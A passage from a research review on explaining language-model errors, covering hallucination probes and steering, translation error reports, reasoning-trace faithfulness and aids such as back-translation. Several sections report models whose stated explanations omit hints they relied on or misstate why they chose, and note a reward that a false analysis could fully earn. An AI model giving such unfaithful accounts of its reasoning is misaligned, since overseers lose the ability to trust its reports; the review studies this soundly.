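These results only partly fit the account. If familiarity switched off a default refusal, amplifying it should have had a large effect, and there was room for one. It seems more accurate to say that unfamiliarity triggers the refusal in this model. The feature for unknown names also appears to interfere with recall. Amplifying it made certain attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend to the name less, even when the name was a known one.

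This result may not explain why a model invented a particular fact. The added directions were about twice as large as the model's state, so a signal of normal strength may not have the same effect. Comparison with random features makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but the effects were weaker in the larger models. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a feature that distinguishes correct from wrong answers, and the best one in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a ranking score of only 73.2.

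To explain the invented year of birth, a developer could check whether the feature for known names was active at the founder's name, then reduce the feature's activation and see whether the assistant declines to answer. The founder shares a name with a famous surgeon, so an outsider can replace the name with an obviously made-up one. If the assistant declines for the made-up name but gives a year for the founder, the familiar name probably led it to answer.

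### Unsupported replies in the training data

A model may also have learned from its training conversations to add things that its document doesn't support. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of conversations in which one speaker had a short document to draw on. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each collection, then judged replies from three models trained on the same data: GPT-2; DoHA, which processes the document and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained to stay close to the document. The table shows the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

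| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia put the share even higher, at 74.4%. A reply counted as unsupported if the text didn't confirm it, even if it was true, so these rates don't measure falsehood. Over half of the unsupported content consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which people naturally share in conversation. A model that learns to do the same may express opinions and feelings too, for example by telling a patient that it loves the clinic's new waiting room.

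GPT-2 produced clearly more unsupported replies than the people it learned from, so the data can't be the only cause. Dziri and colleagues suspect several others, including the random choice of tokens, but did not test them. An investigator can test the effect of random choice by having the system pick the most likely token at every step. Small differences in the table mean little, since each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. On the last two collections, CTRL produced unsupported replies about as often as people did.

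CTRL had a low rate of departures from the document on Wizard of Wikipedia, but training had replaced them with replies that missed the request. The linguists classed 42% of its replies there as uncooperative, mostly because it copied chunks of the text without fitting them to the conversation.

All three models are far older than today's assistants and learned from different data, so the percentages don't apply to current systems, but the cause still might. If a system keeps making the same kind of unsupported remark whatever the document contains, a developer should read a sample of its training replies before looking for an explanation in the document.

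### When the model's states already separate right from wrong

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a wrong reply can be corrected from inside the model when its internal states contain the information for a correct one. The test used medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. A model read 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, and wrote an assessment of each. A program then searched the assessments for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

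Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards by this measure. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Its ranking score was 98.2. Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 hazards. Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

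- They set the 20 concepts most closely associated with the type of hazard to chosen values in Steerling.
- They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen and held 20 hazard features at the levels typical of detected hazards.
- They added the difference between Qwen's average states for detected and missed hazards at layer 22, a form of activation patching.
- They added the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe worked best, and called it a truthfulness separator vector.

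| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The last two methods gained 11 and 15 cases overall, although the paper's conclusion reports a net gain only for the separator vector. These two methods are nearly the same, applied one layer apart. The researchers calculated both differences from the cases they were trying to correct, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, so it doesn't show whether the changes caused more false alarms.

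The autoencoder features failed completely, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had a strong effect on refusals. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A simpler possibility is that their autoencoder was poor. They had to train it from scratch on about 63,000 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at once, which is a lot for a method meant to isolate a few.

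The reported gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions is the probe's ranking score minus the share of hazards Qwen detected, which are different quantities. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and Qwen's replies were right in 70%. Even this gap of 26 points may be partly an artefact of the program that checked the replies, because Qwen often recommended urgent action in words that the program didn't look for, such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better program counted 73% of the hazards as detected, so Qwen may have detected about 40 of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed.

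The probe may not have detected medical knowledge. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier given only who wrote each case would get a ranking score of about 83. The probe scored 96 at Qwen's first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words, so much of the information was in the choice of words. Finding that information in the model's states therefore does not show that the model had recognised a hazard. A fairer test would train and evaluate the probe only on the physician's cases.

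The study used single messages and two fairly small models, and did not test conversations. For dialogue, it suggests that locating information inside a model may not help correct a reply. Even if a probe found the Friday exception in the clinic assistant's state, strengthening that part of the state might do nothing or spoil other replies. Rewriting the page as "Monday to Thursday until 6, Friday until 5" is easier, and anyone can check whether it works.

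Basu and colleagues also propose using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The probe would then only have to detect errors, not correct them. But someone would first have to collect labelled examples of each kind of error, and a probe trained to detect medical hazards would not detect a wrong closing time.

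## Explanations written in words: reasoning traces and error reports

Many people would prefer an explanation in ordinary sentences, because highlighted words, probabilities and internal features take some skill to interpret. A model can write one about its own output, either beforehand in a reasoning trace or afterwards. A second model can also read a finished translation and write a report on its errors. This report explains why the translation was judged good or bad, but not why the translation system made the errors, because the second model sees only the source and the translation.

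Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation*, give the example of "Things became complicated", translated into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The verb should be "wurden", since "bekamen" means "received". A metric (a program that scores translations) gives this one 0.8 out of 1. One explanation of the score is that the verb is wrong but the meaning is easy to guess. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. The first is far more plausible, but nobody can tell from the text which one is true of the metric. Neither explains why the translation system wrote "bekamen". The word's resemblance to "became" may have misled the system, and an investigator could test this by changing "became" to "grew".

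Leiter and colleagues call a metric explainable if it or a separate program can make the metric's output or decision process clearer to a certain audience. This includes explanations that reveal nothing about how the metric works. They argue that such explanations are good enough for someone correcting a translation, because if the score is right and an expert finds the explanation plausible, the explanation very likely describes the translation correctly. But a developer who wants to know why a metric gives bad scores needs a faithful explanation, since a merely plausible one could hide the fault.

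### Error reports from a second model

In *xTower*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write such reports. They had GPT-4 explain 63,188 errors that people had marked in translations, then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of TowerBase on the results. xTower reads the source and a translation with the errors already marked, explains each error, and then writes a corrected translation. In their example, a translation uses "Lawinenschilder" for "avalanche beacons". xTower's format explains that the German word means avalanche signs, whereas beacons are devices for finding people under the snow. This explanation names and locates the error and points to the correct alternative, "Lawinensuchgeräte", but the investigator still has to find the cause.

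The marks can come from people or from the quality estimator xCOMET, and the explanations are only as good as the marks. Annotators rated how well each explanation related to the marked words, on a scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, the average was 4.4 with human marks and 3.5 with xCOMET's. Treviso and colleagues also sorted the explanations by whether the marked words were really wrong, and counted a rating of at least 4 as good:

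| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The marked words are wrong | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| The marked words are correct | 27.8% | 26.8% |

More than half of the marks were therefore on correct text. In about half of those cases, xTower still gave a useful answer, for example that a marked German phrase was correct and idiomatic. In the other half, its answer was irrelevant or a vague complaint about style.

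xTower's corrections did improve the translations. For English to German, the average score on COMET, a widely used neural metric, rose from 78.4 to 81.3 with xCOMET's marks. But GPT-3.5 scored 82.7 by translating the source from scratch, so a better translation does not prove that the explanation was right or even necessary.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained a metric that needs no marks. It writes an analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, and then a score from 0 to 100. In training, the model scored two translations of the same source and received the reward

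r = r_rank × (1 − βψ)

where r_rank is 1 if the two scores put the translations in the same order as human scores do, and 0 otherwise. ψ grows with the distance between the model's scores and the human ones, and β sets how much that distance matters. The reward depends only on the scores, so a model could earn all of it with a false analysis. Tan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor explanations, but it made little difference and they left it out.

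They then had GPT-4o-mini rate the "faithfulness" of 900 analyses, meaning how well the source and the translation supported each one, and report high average ratings. This tests whether the criticisms are accurate, but not whether they led to the score. To test whether a criticism affected the score, one could delete it from the analysis and have the model write the score again.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the analyses help a translator model to revise its own work. These are the average xCOMET-XXL scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

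| Translator | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with xTower's explanations | Revised with Remedy-R's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 63.4 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| 14 billion | 68.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| 32 billion | 70.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.2 |

The written feedback helped, but about half or more of the improvement came from simply trying again. An analysis also doesn't guarantee a sensible score. The smallest Remedy-R model gave "translations" that just repeated the source an average score of at least 77, although the largest gave them less than 3.

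Some newer tools list errors without explaining them. The prompt in *TQLite* (2026) requests only the severity and category of each error and the words concerned, "with no additional explanation". *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) also requests a list of wrong passages, copied exactly from the translation, with the severity of each. Such lists are easy for a program to process, but if the translation omits "nicht", there are no words to copy. The model would have to mark something nearby, and a reader might not realise that the problem is an omission.

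Explaining a metric's score faithfully requires examining the metric itself. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) scored each word of a translation by its importance to COMET and checked whether the important words were those experts had marked as errors. Word scores based on comparing the translation with the reference alone matched the experts' marks better than those based on the source alone, with ranking scores of 67.9 and 61.4, where 50 is chance. The researchers suggest that COMET may sometimes largely ignore the source. The word scores also had trouble locating errors in negation, names and numbers that the researchers had inserted on purpose. Either the metric or the method of scoring words could be responsible. If it is the metric, then "the score is low because 'not' is missing" might correctly identify an error in the translation but give the wrong reason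 for the score.

### Reasoning traces in translation

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes explanations that a model writes after its answer from reasoning that it writes before. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the translation, though it may correctly describe what did. A reasoning trace can influence the translation, but the model may translate directly from the source without using it.

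Models do not seem to need reasoning traces to translate well. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, had four models translate from English into nine languages with and without reasoning. All four had lower average scores with reasoning on the xCOMET-XL metric, by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. In most traces, the model worked through the text in pieces, translating each one once without considering alternatives. As a rough measure of reconsideration, the researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which appeared only about once per nine traces from DeepSeek-R1.

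Rajaee and colleagues also inserted one model's trace into another's reasoning. Traces from Claude 4 Opus, the best translator of the four, improved DeepSeek-R1's translations but not Command-A-Reasoning's, so how much a trace affects the translation depends on the model. These models date from 2025. The researchers did get better translations when they trained a model on traces containing drafts and revisions, so the weakness may come from the kind of reasoning that models learn from other tasks.

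### Errors in the trace and errors in the translation

Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, examined whether the traces themselves are right. They distinguish four cases:

| | Translation correct | Translation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No error found in the trace | Potentially aligned | Silent translation error |
| Error found in the trace | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, wrong reason |

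In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B had to translate "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its trace, it chose "plumilla" (a pen nib) instead of "plumón" (down feathers). It then used "plumilla" in the translation, so both the reason and the answer were wrong.

They had two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, each translate 100 English sentences into Spanish, French, German, Mandarin, Japanese, Urdu and Cantonese. GPT-5.2 acted as judge and looked for three kinds of error in each sentence of the trace:

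- The trace misreads the source. For example, it takes the "bug" that crashed a computer system for a living organism.
- The translation departs from a decision in the trace.
- The trace contradicts itself. For example, it corrects "banco" to "orilla" because the bank is next to a river, then goes back to "banco" without a reason.

The judge examined each trace five times and counted an error only if it found it at least three times. Errors that the model later corrected did not count. The judge found errors in 510 of Qwen's 700 traces and 561 of Ministral's, with an average of more than three per trace. For Qwen, the share of traces with errors ranged from 54% for Mandarin to 97% for Urdu.

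Since these rates are so high, Bao and Carpuat had people check whether the errors were real. For Spanish and Urdu, three bilingual language specialists each judged 30 of Qwen's translations, then the errors that the judge had flagged in the traces:

| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Translations without a major error | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Flagged errors | 189 | 58 |
| Confirmed by the specialists | 176 (93.1%) | 29 (50.0%) |
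| Rejected by the specialists | 3 (1.6%) | 22 (37.9%) |
| Confirmed errors visible in the translation | 41.1% | 84.0% |

The judge was reliable only where the translations were bad. In Spanish, it flagged reasonable word choices and ambiguities that came from the source, such as whether a "garage" is a workshop or a place to park. It also applied grammatical rules more strictly than native speakers would.

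This is a problem for auditing good translations, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real errors are rare. Qwen's Spanish traces average about 39 sentences, so 22 rejected flags in 30 traces means that only about 2% of sentences were wrongly flagged. But there were so few real errors that these false alarms still made up a large share of the flags. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the judge wrongly flagged many more steps in Spanish than in Urdu, where the traces were about as long.

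An auditor should therefore have someone who knows both languages confirm each flag before acting on it. Even a confirmed flag on a correct translation does not establish "right answer, wrong reason", because that label applies only if the translation depends on the bad step. For example, a trace may misstate a grammatical rule while the model produces the right form for some other reason. Bao and Carpuat do not report how many of the 24 correct Spanish translations came with a confirmed error. The specialists checked only flagged steps, so the number of errors that the judge missed is unknown.

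### Editing the trace

To find out whether the errors in the traces caused errors in the translations, Bao and Carpuat changed the traces and had the same model translate again. They made six kinds of change:

- Hedging puts "Possibly, but this should be verified against the source" before the faulty sentence.
- Removal deletes the sentence.
- Re-reasoning deletes the sentence and everything after it, tells the model what was wrong, and lets it continue from there.
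- A single hint leaves the trace as it is and adds a note about one error.
- Multiple hints do the same for all the errors in the trace.
- Hindsight replaces the whole trace with one that the model wrote after seeing the reference translation.

The table shows the percentage of flagged errors that each change resolved. The ranges cover Spanish, French, German, Mandarin and Japanese.

| Change | Qwen, five languages | Qwen, Urdu | Ministral, five languages | Ministral, Urdu |
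|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0–6% | 0.5% | 41–60% | 20% |
| Removal | 3–7% | 0.3% | 47–61% | 41% |
| Re-reasoning | 50–62% | 0.3% | 52–70% | 47% |
| Single hint | 21–32% | 0% | 64–82% | 32% |
| Multiple hints | 23–38% | 0% | 60–82% | 30% |
| Hindsight | 72–84% | 0.3% | 84–89% | 35% |

Cantonese was also difficult. No change resolved more than 2.2% of the errors for Qwen, and hindsight resolved only 13.1% for Ministral.

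Resolving the flagged errors seldom improved the translations. After re-reasoning, COMET scores (on a scale where 1 is about the best) fell by at most 0.016 for Qwen but by 0.07 to 0.20 for Ministral, so the new reasoning must have introduced other problems. Hindsight worked best overall, but outside Urdu it raised scores by at most 0.025, and it lowered them slightly for Spanish.

Bao and Carpuat conclude that removing reasoning errors does little to resolve translation errors, which suggests that reasoning in machine translation has limited faithfulness. That fits Qwen much better than Ministral, for which merely hedging a faulty sentence resolved about half of the errors in five languages. But Ministral's figures are also odd, because hedging leaves the wrong claim in the trace and the COMET scores hardly changed. Perhaps the translations changed because the model was working under new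 conditions. Replaying the unedited trace and counting how many errors disappear anyway would test this, but the published results don't include that comparison.

The new conditions were quite different from the original ones. In most tests, the researchers turned off the model's thinking and put the trace into the prompt, with an instruction to use it. A model may treat a trace in its prompt as advice, but its own reasoning as work already done. The experiment therefore measures how well a model follows a supplied trace, and the model may have used the trace differently when it first translated the sentence.

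Another possible reason for the low rates is that a trace often repeats the same decision. As Rajaee and colleagues observed, models tend to translate the text within the trace. If Qwen chose "plumilla" in one sentence and used it in a draft three sentences later, deleting the first sentence would leave the draft for the model to copy. "Plumilla" would then survive even though the model was relying on its trace. This would also help explain why re-reasoning, which deletes everything after the error, did so much better than removal. But re-reasoning also tells the model what the error was, which could also account for its success.

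Hindsight has a similar problem. A trace written with the reference in view can reveal the answer, so its success does not show that better reasoning leads to better translations. The models apparently did not just copy the reference, though, because COMET scores normally rise with closeness to the reference, and copying would have raised them more.

The hints are also hard to interpret. The paper's main text describes them as coming from the reference, but according to its appendix they came from the judge's notes. For Urdu, hindsight raised Qwen's COMET score by 0.107, the largest gain in the experiment, yet only one of 399 errors was counted as resolved. Either the much better translations still contained nearly all the same errors, or the count of resolved errors does not work for Urdu.

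The study shows that correcting one sentence of a trace is a poor way to repair a translation by Qwen, but not whether the trace caused the error. An investigator with access to the model can run a stricter test on a single translation. The investigator replaces "plumilla" with "plumón" everywhere in the trace, keeps the edited trace in the model's own reasoning, and compares the probabilities of the two words with those under the unedited trace. If "plumilla" still leads "plumón" by as much as before, the trace did not cause the error.

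### What question answering adds

Most research on the faithfulness of traces uses questions with a fixed set of answers, where it is easy to see whether an answer changes. A trace can mislead in two ways. The answer may not depend on the trace, or it may depend on something the trace leaves out.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues damaged models' reasoning traces to test whether their answers to multiple-choice questions depended on them. According to Bao and Carpuat's summary, the answers often stayed the same after substantial changes to the traces, and larger models were often less faithful. In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), Paul and colleagues separated a question's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace, and found that none of the models they tested had consistently high indirect effects.

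Their approach also works for translation. An investigator could change "a chick's down" to "a chick's beak" in the source but keep the old trace. If the Spanish now has "pico" (beak), the model is following the source, and if it still has "plumilla", the model is following the trace. The investigator could also run the reverse test by keeping the original source and swapping in the trace for the beak sentence.

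Traces matter for some tasks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) swapped traces between languages on the mathematics problems in MGSM. Traces in languages with little training data lowered accuracy on questions in well-represented languages, while swaps in the other direction could raise accuracy. Cutting the beginning or middle of a trace generally did less harm than cutting the end, where the model has usually reached its result. A late draft in a translation trace may therefore matter more than an early step. But traces may matter more in mathematics than in translation, because a model often has to calculate intermediate results before it can answer a mathematics problem.

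Turpin and colleagues studied omitted causes in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used prompts that pushed models towards particular answers and found explanations that did not mention this influence. Chen and colleagues found a similar result in newer systems in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Bao and Carpuat, the models frequently failed to mention hints they had relied on, especially in harder tasks.

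Searching a trace for errors can't reveal a cause that the trace omits. Suppose a reasoning model had learned, like the model Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained, to write the informal French "tu" after "However". Its trace might attribute "tu" to the friendly tone of the sentence. A judge would find no error in that explanation, and the real reason would show only if "However" were removed.

### Dialogue models' accounts of their own replies

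Users can ask a dialogue system why it gave a reply, and it will nearly always produce an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt such answers. A model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. And because a model may give different replies and explanations each time, it is hard to test whether any one explanation is true.

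Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

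NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it (invented figures), the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making, which *From Plausible to Actionable* doubts.

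Even the best explanations achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models predicted the next answer incorrectly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Every task in the study was a choice between two answers, so the scores may not apply to free conversation.

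Users can test an explanation in the same way. Suppose the clinic's assistant offers 9 a.m. to a patient who works every morning, and explains that the clinic has no open afternoon appointments. The investigator can add some to the page and ask again. If the assistant still offers 9 a.m., the explanation was probably false or incomplete.

The model can also suggest the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the open Qwen models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones. Anyone can try a suggested edit directly, whereas a general explanation first has to be turned into a prediction.

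Explanations of a mistake need particular care if the model has already been told that it was wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six chat models to match three exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when the models were given the answers without any background, DeepSeek had the highest average confidence of the six, 88%, and the lowest accuracy, 23%, which is below the one-third expected from guessing.

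The study used only three texts and identified mentions of stereotypes by keyword search. Each session was separate, so an insight in one could not have improved the model's guesses in another. DeepSeek V4's admission is weak evidence of what happened, because a model that has just learned the right answer can infer that stereotyping is a likely explanation, much as an outside reader would. The explanation may still be true. A better test would be to rewrite the teenager's answer in a casual style, keep its content, and see whether the model then attributes it to the 17-year-old.

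## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An English speaker who knows no German has to trust an error report that corrects "bekamen" to "wurden", just as she had to trust the German translation of her message. In *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Robertson, Deng and colleagues surveyed 119 people who regularly rely on machine translation, and 93% had come across poor translations. Some checked translations by translating the text back into their own language, comparing several systems or looking words up. Asking someone who knew both languages worked particularly well, but such a person is often unavailable. The respondents mostly worked in research or technology and knew English well, so other users may find it even harder to check a translation.

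Researchers have tested several aids for people in this position. Like error reports, these aids help people judge a translation but do not show why the system produced it.

### Decisions before and after help

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, define reliance by comparing a person's decision before and after seeing an aid:

| Before help | After help | Name |
|---|---|---|
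| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Under-reliance |

This is reliance on the aid. It can differ from reliance on the system, which is excessive when someone accepts an output they should have rejected. Someone who rejects a good translation because of a false warning has relied too much on the aid, but not on the translation. Someone who shares a bad translation because the aid failed to flag it counts as under-relying if they had already meant to share it.

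### Four aids compared

Ki and colleagues recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. The participants imagined passing on official information about COVID-19 to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, half of them safe to share, and decided whether to share each one or have a bilingual person review it first. They then decided again with one of four aids, which stayed the same for all 20 sentences:

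- Error highlights marked the Spanish words that the quality estimator xCOMET-XXL had classified as wrong.
- A written explanation by the language model Llama 3 70B assessed the translation. The researchers had told the model to use fewer than three sentences.
- A back-translation showed what Google Translate produced when it translated the Spanish into English again.
- A question-and-answer table listed questions about the English original. Llama answered each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation, and matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

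For example, if the original mentions severe symptoms but the Spanish says mild ones, the table might ask "What kind of symptoms?" and show "severe" next to "mild" in blue. These were the results:

| Aid | Right before help | Right after help | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.78% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.22% | 21.1% |
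| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

All the improvements except the one from highlights were statistically significant. The group with tables, which had started with the highest accuracy, ended up significantly more accurate than the groups with explanations or highlights, but not significantly more accurate than the group with back-translations. Back-translations produced a slightly larger gain than tables, 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6. No group looked at the sentences a second time without an aid, so part of each gain may come from reconsidering.

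Tables and back-translations may have worked better because they let people compare two English texts. A participant who sees "severe" in one and "mild" in the other can judge the difference without knowing any Spanish. With only a verdict on the Spanish, people can't make that comparison and must either believe the verdict or ignore it. One participant complained that the highlights were pointless because they didn't show what the marked words meant. Another liked the explanations because they "Gave me the answers", though this is helpful only if the answers are right.

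The experiment does not prove that this is why the tables did better. The tables' colours are also a kind of verdict, and Ki and colleagues do not report how often each aid was right. Llama's explanations may have misled more people simply because they contained more mistakes. To separate the two causes, researchers could show one group a correct verdict and another a back-translation that reveals the same error, then repeat the test with a misleading version of each.

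### Good and bad translations judged separately

Accuracy differed greatly between the aids, which the overall figure does not show. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts of individual decisions and differ by up to two percentage points from the averages the researchers report.

| Aid | Good translations accepted, before and after | Bad translations rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
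| Question-and-answer table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Written explanation | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
| Error highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |

Explanations helped people reject bad translations about as much as tables did, but they also led people to reject slightly more good ones, whereas people with tables accepted more good ones. In the explanation group, 31 of the 48 changes from right to wrong were decisions not to share a good translation, so the group's high rate of over-reliance mostly reflects excessive caution. For health advice, withholding a good translation is usually less serious than sharing a false instruction, although it still delays useful information.

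In the other three groups, people remained clearly better at judging good translations than bad ones. One reason is that they tended to trust the translations from the start, and calling a translation safe is correct only when it is good. Before getting any help, participants called 73% of the good translations safe, but also 49% of the bad ones.

The bad translations were also hard to spot. In most of them, the researchers had changed, omitted or added a detail in otherwise sound text, and a reader comparing two long English sentences can overlook one word. The labels for these translations were also less certain. Five bilingual annotators had agreed unanimously on the good translations, but on average only about 80% of them called a bad one unsafe.

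The experiment covered one language pair and one subject area, and only 18 people used each aid. The researchers planted the errors in human translations, which may have favoured back-translation. The Spanish was otherwise sound, so most differences between the original English and the back-translation would point to a real problem. Machine translations can contain awkward wording and several errors at once, which would make the comparison harder.

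### Back-translation in hospitals and on web forms

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used real machine errors. Their 65 participants were physicians who knew no Chinese. Each saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Chinese translations by Google Translate. The physicians first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. They then decided again with one of two aids. Thirty physicians saw a quality estimate in words, such as a statement that the translation kept most of the meaning, and 35 saw a back-translation. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated how dangerous each was.

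The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, an average score over all decisions. A right decision made with confidence c, on a scale from 1 to 5, adds c/5 and a wrong one subtracts c/5, so confident mistakes lower the average the most. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently out of 100, with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations.

Back-translations were much better than quality estimates at revealing the dangerous errors. For an instruction to take two antibiotics at stated doses, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation rightly withheld the faulty Chinese version, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Of the nine translations with at least moderate clinical risk, the quality estimator had rated two as consistent with the source, so physicians who trusted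 it would have let those errors through. Both aids often failed on a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, where only 31% of physicians with a back-translation and 23% of those with a quality estimate decided correctly.

Quality estimates gave better results than back-translation when the translation was adequate, probably because a poor back-translation can make a good translation look wrong. In this study, the same system translated medical text in both directions, and an error in the back-translation would look just like an error in the Chinese translation.

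Translating back can also hide an error. Suppose "The bank was muddy", said of a riverbank, becomes "El banco estaba embarrado", which uses the Spanish word for a financial bank. The back-translation will probably match the original exactly. A question-and-answer table built on that back-translation would also miss the error, because the answer to "What was muddy?" would be "the bank" both times. An error report could expose the mistake by explaining what "banco" means.

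A back-translation that matches the original text can reassure people without good reason. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had 52 English speakers use machine translation to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied with the result, and native speakers then rated the translations. Seeing a back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. Confidence correlated only weakly with rated quality (0.14).

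Rewording sometimes helped. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" used the word for an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. In another case, replacing "has expired" with "is out of date" made the translation worse. The translations already averaged 4.19 out of 5, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment also asked people to produce a better translation rather than reject a bad one. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Ki and colleagues, but they show that users' greater confidence is no evidence that an aid works.

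### Highlights for people who know both languages

Highlights are more useful to readers who can understand the highlighted words. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents a method that marks pairs of phrases that differ in meaning between a source and its translation. It uses a model to score how similar the two texts are in meaning. The method deletes one pair of corresponding phrases at a time and highlights the pair whose removal most improves the score, favoring short phrases. It then repeats this on the remaining text.

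Unlike highlights on the translation alone, the method can also mark omissions, because it can pair a phrase with nothing. In an example from the paper, the method highlights the English words "for many years", which have no equivalent in the French.

Briakou and colleagues asked people who knew Portuguese and English to look for serious errors in translations into English, with and without highlights. The researchers had reversed the meaning of ten translations by changing a word or two, for example from "benefits" to "harms". Participants identified 54% of these reversals as major errors without highlights and 72% with them. For ten other planted errors, such as invented or untranslated text, the rate rose only from 52% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. Participants marked these other errors fairly often without highlights, but some rated them as minor.

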